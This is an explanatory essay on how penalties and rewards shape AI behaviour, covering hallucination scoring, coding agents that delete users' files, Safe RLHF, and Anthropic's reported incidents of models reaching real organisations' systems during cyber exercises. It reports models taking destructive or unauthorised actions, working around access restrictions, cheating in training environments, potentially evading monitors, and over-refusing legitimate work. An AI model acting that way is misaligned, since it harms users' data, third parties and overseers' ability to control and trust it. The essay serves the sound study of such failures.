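Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this fact to help explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A blind guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365, so on a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores about 1/365 of a point on average,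 while "I don't know" scores 0.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect

$$p - k(1-p)$$

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer therefore sets

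$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67%.)

This is the break-even formula for a car that crashes before it has earned anything. A very small penalty stops the wildest guesses. A blind guess at a birthday loses points on average if the penalty is above 1/364 of a point, but a model that is 60% sure will keep answering until the penalty exceeds 1.5 points.

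Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare their models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Developers want high scores on these tests, so the scoring rules influence training even if no one uses them directly as a reward function. This conclusion is based on the scoring rules rather than on an experiment with trained models.

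Scoring only partly explains why language models make errors. A model first learns to imitate text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to make up at least 20% of birthdays. A better penalty can teach the model when to hold back, but it can't supply the missing facts.

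The proposed remedy is to state the required confidence and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing benchmarks. If the penalty is secret, no single model is best, because guessing scores well under a light penalty but badly under a heavy one. A model given the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, like the simulated cars that received their collision weight as an input. Some national exams, including India's engineering entrance exam, already deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so.

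The formula converts a required confidence level into points, but someone still has to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-world harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. Their scheme also penalises all wrong answers equally, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong drug dose.

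### Scoring and training with the penalty

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies such a penalty to commercial products that look up documents before they answer. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The researchers didn't tell the products about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how often each one, as sold, declines to answer.

Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one product answers all of 100 questions and gets 85 right, while another answers 70 and gets 68 right. The first ranks higher on ordinary accuracy, by 85 to 68. With a penalty of four points per wrong answer, the first scores 85 − 60 = 25 and the second scores 68 − 8 = 60.

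*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests whether models respond to a penalty they know about. The researchers gave 11 leading models questions from three sets, including school mathematics and medicine, with "I don't know" as an option. In one version, they set the penalty for a wrong answer at 100 points and told the model to maximise its expected reward. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% confident, and a blind guess among four options loses almost 75 points on average.

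Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Reinforced Hesitation, from *Honesty over Accuracy*, trains a separate model for each penalty. The 2026 paper's method, RLEC, gives finer control over the confidence target, and the researchers report that it largely preserves the model's general abilities.

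A heavy penalty for wrong answers can also make a language model too cautious, like a car that stays parked to avoid crashing. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right but can't yet tell which of its answers are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering everything scores an average of 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3 per question, while answering nothing scores 0. Training could push the model towards saying "I don't know" to everything before it learns to judge its own answers.

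Otherwise, the problem is much easier here than in driving. Each question is a single decision, so small rewards can't add up over time. Wrong answers are also common enough for a model to learn from and for researchers to count.

### Agents that can delete a user's work

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, often for hours, to complete a programming task. If its reward depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests, deleting someone else's files does not lower its reward. The penalty for damage is then missing, rather than too small. Stopping to ask the user earns nothing, so any action with some chance of completing the task scores higher on average than stopping, for the same reason that guessing scores higher than answering "I don't know".

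OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to training who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and gave the model extra reward if it left those edits alone.

The next step was to teach models to clean up their own changes, which is harder because they have to tell those changes from the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores from 0 to 1 for both skills.

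| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work during clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test, which matched its new training, but did worse than its predecessor on both measures of clean-up. Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone in one kind of situation evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be careful in another. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in over 40% of these deliberately difficult cases.

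An agent can avoid every destructive action by doing nothing, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a combined score for completing a hard task without overwriting the user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, scored 0.83 for avoiding destructive actions, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both had a combined score of 0.44. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautionary instructions to get good results on this test, and trained GPT-5.6 not to need them.

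An agent can't earn a good combined score by doing nothing, but the score has the same weakness as a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know". An agent that destroys the user's data and an agent that stops and leaves the task unfinished both get 0. A developer who chose between models on this score alone would treat the two failures as equally bad. OpenAI largely solves this problem by also publishing the avoidance score.

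### When persistence pays

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tested it by having it continue recorded coding sessions from OpenAI staff in a simulation. Another program graded the results. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one real session, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

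OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause, and says that instructions stressing persistence can strengthen the effect. It describes the absolute rates as low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog article about the system card, gives the rate of destructive behaviour in the simulation as 0.019%, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

The earlier comparison between fast and slow driving shows how such an increase could raise an agent's score. If these were rates per task, a finished task earned one point, and the extra persistence completed one more task in every 100, persistence would gain 0.01 points per task and add 0.00016 destructive actions. The persistent agent would score higher unless the penalty for each destructive action was more than about 62 times the reward for a finished task. OpenAI doesn't say that it weighted the two this way, and outsiders can't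 check, because AI companies generally don't publish their reward functions.

Some destructive actions are plain errors. After its release, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases where they had given it full access to their computers. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as calling this "an honest mistake" in handling a folder. A heavier penalty might make an agent check more carefully, but an agent that doesn't realise a command will delete the files has no reason to avoid it.

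Later models did better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released after GPT-5.6, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a system card from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a destructive rate of 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview in similar tests, against 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests started the model from prepared text, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

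Penalties are harder to apply reliably when training language model agents than in a driving simulator, which always registers a collision. Whether deleting a file is a disaster depends on what the user wanted, and a grader can miss it. If the penalty is K and the grader notices a fraction d of destructive actions, the average penalty is dK. A penalty of 1,000 points applied one time in ten discourages the agent no more than a penalty of 100 applied every time. Raising K makes up for the missed cases, but also increases what the agent gains by avoiding detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that detects attempts to leave a closed test environment. The company modified the version it uses in training so that models wouldn't learn to evade the monitor.

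### Helpfulness and harm as two signals

Chatbots raise a similar problem when a user asks for something dangerous. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. If one judgement covers both helpfulness and harm, the resulting reward implicitly sets how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given harm. Ramirez and colleagues warn that if the penalty for unsafe responses is fixed, a model that should never give them may still give a few because doing so makes it modestly more helpful.

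In Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, people judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. One model learns to predict helpfulness and another learns to predict harm. Training then uses the Lagrangian method to make the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit.

Like other limits on averages, this one can be met even when some responses are harmful, especially because predicted harm can be negative for a safe response. A chatbot could in principle offset harmful answers with very safe ones. For example, scores of −3 and +2 average −0.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

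OpenAI has since used the same idea of helpfulness within limits, though not necessarily the same algorithm. Its earlier model o3 learned to decide whether to refuse a request. OpenAI considers this yes-or-no choice especially unsuitable for fields like biology, where the same question may come from a student or an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful response that its safety policy allows, such as a general explanation without the dangerous details. GPT-5 was safer than o3, particularly on such ambiguous questions.

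Suppose a user is malicious with probability h, and a full answer is worth 1 point if the user is honest but does 99 points of harm if the user is malicious. A general answer does no harm and, for simplicity, is worth 0.6 points whoever the user is. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, refusing is better once h exceeds 1%. If it can also give a general answer, the full answer is best when h is below 0.4% and the general answer is best above that, so refusing is never best and honest users always get at least a general answer.

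OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It also acknowledges that they hinder some legitimate work, and lets users retry a blocked request with a less capable model. If developers counted only blocked attacks, a safeguard that blocked every request would get a perfect score, so they also need to measure how many requests are wrongly blocked.

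### Reckless actions on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

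The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded the target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case, because it continued despite strong evidence that it was acting on the real internet.

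The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, where it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

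Anthropic found no single root cause for these incidents, and its explanations go beyond the crashing car's combination of too much reward for finishing and too little penalty for harm. The exercises gave the models false information about internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company. Much of the models' training also takes place in simulations, which may have made them too quick to assume they were in one.

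Anthropic also suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed. An environment is a training task together with the program that scores it. Some environments could be solved only by cheating, or gave full reward to a model that cheated. This fault differs from a light penalty because it directly rewards the wrong behaviour. In a review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments for various problems.

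To test the suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In a simulated exercise with no honest solution, this model attacked another company's systems in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so. The result shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much more serious misbehaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause.

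The explanation closest to an imbalance in rewards is a choice Anthropic made while training Mythos 5. It had built some environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without them. The version without them also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse.

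Anthropic now calls leaving those environments out a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned than newer models. In a later experiment that supports this, the company trained another copy from the same point midway through training, using a wider range of such environments. That copy averaged 2.8 for explaining away inconvenient evidence, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the worst, while the released model averaged 4.1. The experiment didn't isolate the penalty for unnecessary questions, so how much that penalty contributed is unknown.
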